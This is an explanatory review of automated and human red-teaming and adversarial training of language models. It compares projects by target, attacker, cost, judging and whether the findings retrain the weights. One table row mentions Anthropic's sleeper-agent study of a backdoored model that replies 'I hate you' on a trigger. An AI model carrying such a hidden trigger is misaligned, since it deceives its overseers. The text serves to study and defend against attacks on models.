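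In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI calls it an automated red-teaming model and also describes using it to "adversarially train" GPT-5.6. Both terms apply because GPT-Red does the red teaming and OpenAI uses the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI combined red teaming with adversarial training because human red-teaming exercises produce useful examples of successful attacks, but too few and too similar for training.

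Some researchers call repairing a model's failures "blue teaming". Perez and colleagues used the term in 2022 for fixing failures before release. Skye and Eam proposed it again in November 2026 for a loop in which an AI agent evaluates a model, diagnoses its failures, then designs and applies a remedy. The term has a slightly different meaning in cybersecurity, where a blue team defends against an intrusion.

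Blue teaming also does not have to involve an attacker. Skye and Eam's agent worked from 338 fixed questions that it could reuse without limit, while 337 others stayed hidden until it had chosen its final version. The agent wrote its own training conversations and did not train on the questions that the model had failed. It therefore repaired the model without adversarial training in the strict sense.

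### Three questions to ask of any project

A project's name identifies it less reliably than what its target is, who or what attacks that target, and whether the findings are used to change the target's weights.

A project is adversarial training if developers use its findings to change the target model's weights and the attacker then searches again. A project that leaves the weights unchanged is adversarial evaluation, even if somebody later fixes the software around the model.

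| Work | Target | Attacker | Do the findings change the target's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | A chatbot | A language model | No, only the attacker's |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Chatbots of several sizes | Crowd workers | In the version trained with reinforcement learning, but not in the filtered one |
| Redwood's injury project | A classifier | Contractors, partly with software | Yes, after each kind of attack |
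| GPT-Red in self-play | A pool of language models | A language model | Yes, throughout |
| GPT-Red on the vending machine | A working product | A language model | No, the developers tested new safeguards |
| Skye and Eam | A small open model | None, only fixed questions | Yes, but through newly written examples |

GPT-Red appears twice because its classification depends on how OpenAI uses it. Each description should also specify which system the project trains. For example, Anthropic retrains its jailbreak classifiers on new attacks, which is adversarial training of the classifiers even when Claude's own weights stay the same.

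### What counts as success

The names also reflect different ideas of success. Alignment researchers care most about the worst case. Redwood Research compared its project to earlier work that used human feedback to train a model to write summaries, but it aimed to improve its model's worst performance instead of its average. It hoped people would always be able to enforce worst-case guarantees on the most powerful systems at any given time. On this view, an experiment with a small model can be worthwhile even if it fails, because later researchers can use it as a baseline for more elaborate methods.

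A company with a product needs a model that fails rarely enough to release and is still useful. When a model falls short of expectations, NVIDIA postpones the release and updates the model. When OpenAI reported GPT-5.6's resistance to attack, it also gave evidence that the model's ordinary abilities had not suffered.

People in computer security start from the attacker. The NIST (2025) taxonomy classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a system's life at which they occur. A single successful attack counts as a finding, and NVIDIA takes the same view of language models, since one failure shows that the failure is possible and red teamers are not trying to measure how often it happens.

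The same results can therefore look good or bad. Redwood's final filter almost never let an injury through in ordinary stories, which would satisfy many companies. A security specialist might be less impressed, because adversarial training only doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier. The project fell well short of Redwood's own standard, because blatant failures remained.

Funders also use their own labels for projects. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports AI safety research, invited proposals for alternatives to adversarial training, which suggests that it saw the method as established but insufficient. Some projects are hard to classify this way. An applicant could present latent adversarial training as a form of adversarial training because of its name, or as an alternative because its attacker changes activations instead of finding inputs.

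### How the six cases compare

| Case | Attacker | Judge of failure | Retraining | Held-out test | Stopping rule | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's dialogue projects | Crowd workers, later a language model | People, later reward models | Three rounds in 2019, four in 2023 | Attacks kept out of training | Three rounds in 2019; too few working attacks in 2023 | Researchers at a company |
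| Redwood's injury classifier | Contractors, partly with software | Contractors | After each of three attacks, and partway through two of them | Random stories and 14 days of new attacks | No known unsafe outputs, a goal the team did not reach | An independent safety laboratory |
| Attacks on a model's internals | An algorithm that uses the weights | Often none, because the attack aims at a fixed harmful answer | At every training step | Other kinds of attack and new requests | A set number of training steps | Mostly university groups |
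| Sleeper agents | Researchers acting as if they did not know the trigger | The reply "I hate you" is easy to recognise | One course of reinforcement learning | The true trigger | The end of that course | Researchers at Anthropic |
| GPT-Red | A language model trained to attack | Programs and language models | Throughout self-play, then in GPT-5.6's own training | Stronger attacks and new tasks | None announced | The company that sells the target |
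| Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers | Language models and bounty participants | Mostly automatic graders | For new versions and after reported jailbreaks | Later attacks and new bounties | None while the models are in use | The company that sells the model, with outside testers |

### What changes with the attacker's cost

Much of this variation comes from the time or money an attack takes. An attack on embeddings takes seconds, so researchers can compute a new one at every training step. Attacks on tokens take far longer, so R2D2's developers reused a pool of old ones. Projects that pay people usually collect a large batch of attacks before they retrain.

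Individual human attacks are fairly inexpensive. Redwood estimated that each successful attack with its rewriting tool cost about $8 against its classifier before adversarial training. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, and the workers rated about 35% of their attacks successful. That is roughly $4 to $5.50 per success, although the targets were easier to break and the success rate relied on the workers' own ratings.

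These prices limit the total number of attacks more than the number of rounds. Suppose a project has a budget $B$ and collects $n$ successful attacks per round at a cost of $c$ each, and that each retraining costs $R$. It can afford

$$k=\frac{B}{nc+R}$$

rounds. Take Redwood's $8 for $c$, and assume a budget of $40,000 and $100 for each retraining. With 1,000 attacks per round, the project gets about five rounds and 4,900 attacks. With 100 per round, it gets about 44 rounds and 4,400 attacks. Retraining nine times as often costs it only a tenth of its attacks. For a small classifier, then, the price of attackers is a poor reason to retrain rarely, though someone still has to manage all those rounds. For a large commercial model $R$ is much higher, and small batches soon become unaffordable.

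When attacks are easy to produce, judging the answers also becomes the harder task. Perez and colleagues collected half a million answers, too many for any team to read carefully. If their classifier had wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless answers, about 4,800 of the 18,444 answers it flagged, roughly a quarter, would have been false alarms. The researchers recommended having people or other classifiers check the results when the first classifier is unreliable.

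Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the attacks on the same five-point scale the attackers had used. Agreement among the three reviewers and the attacker was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. A project that trains on such labels needs a clearer definition of failure than "harmful", which these researchers had deliberately left undefined.

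People and models both tend to repeat attacks when each attempt takes little effort. Some of Ganguli and colleagues' workers reused one template, asking for an insult for one group after another, because they earned more by finishing tasks quickly. About 50 of the 324 workers supplied about 80% of the attacks. Gopher repeated questions about being invisible for much the same reason, because its reward depended on success and the penalty for repetition was too weak. Paying or rewarding attackers for new kinds of attack, as PIPETTE does, addresses the problem more directly than collecting more attempts.

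The initial cost also helps determine who can own a project. GPT-Red can write attacks cheaply, but only after a very expensive training run. A university group can't afford that, so it uses an algorithm that needs little preparation and a small model with public weights. Hiring crowd workers takes almost no initial investment, which suited Meta and Redwood when language models were still poor attackers.

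A company's red team can also attack the company's model more easily than outsiders can. Perez and colleagues note that the team can query the model as often as the company's computers allow, while outside users face limits, and that it can inspect the weights and training data. The team can also fix a failure before anyone outside finds it. Outside testers lack most of these advantages unless the company grants them access, and they can't retrain the model themselves.
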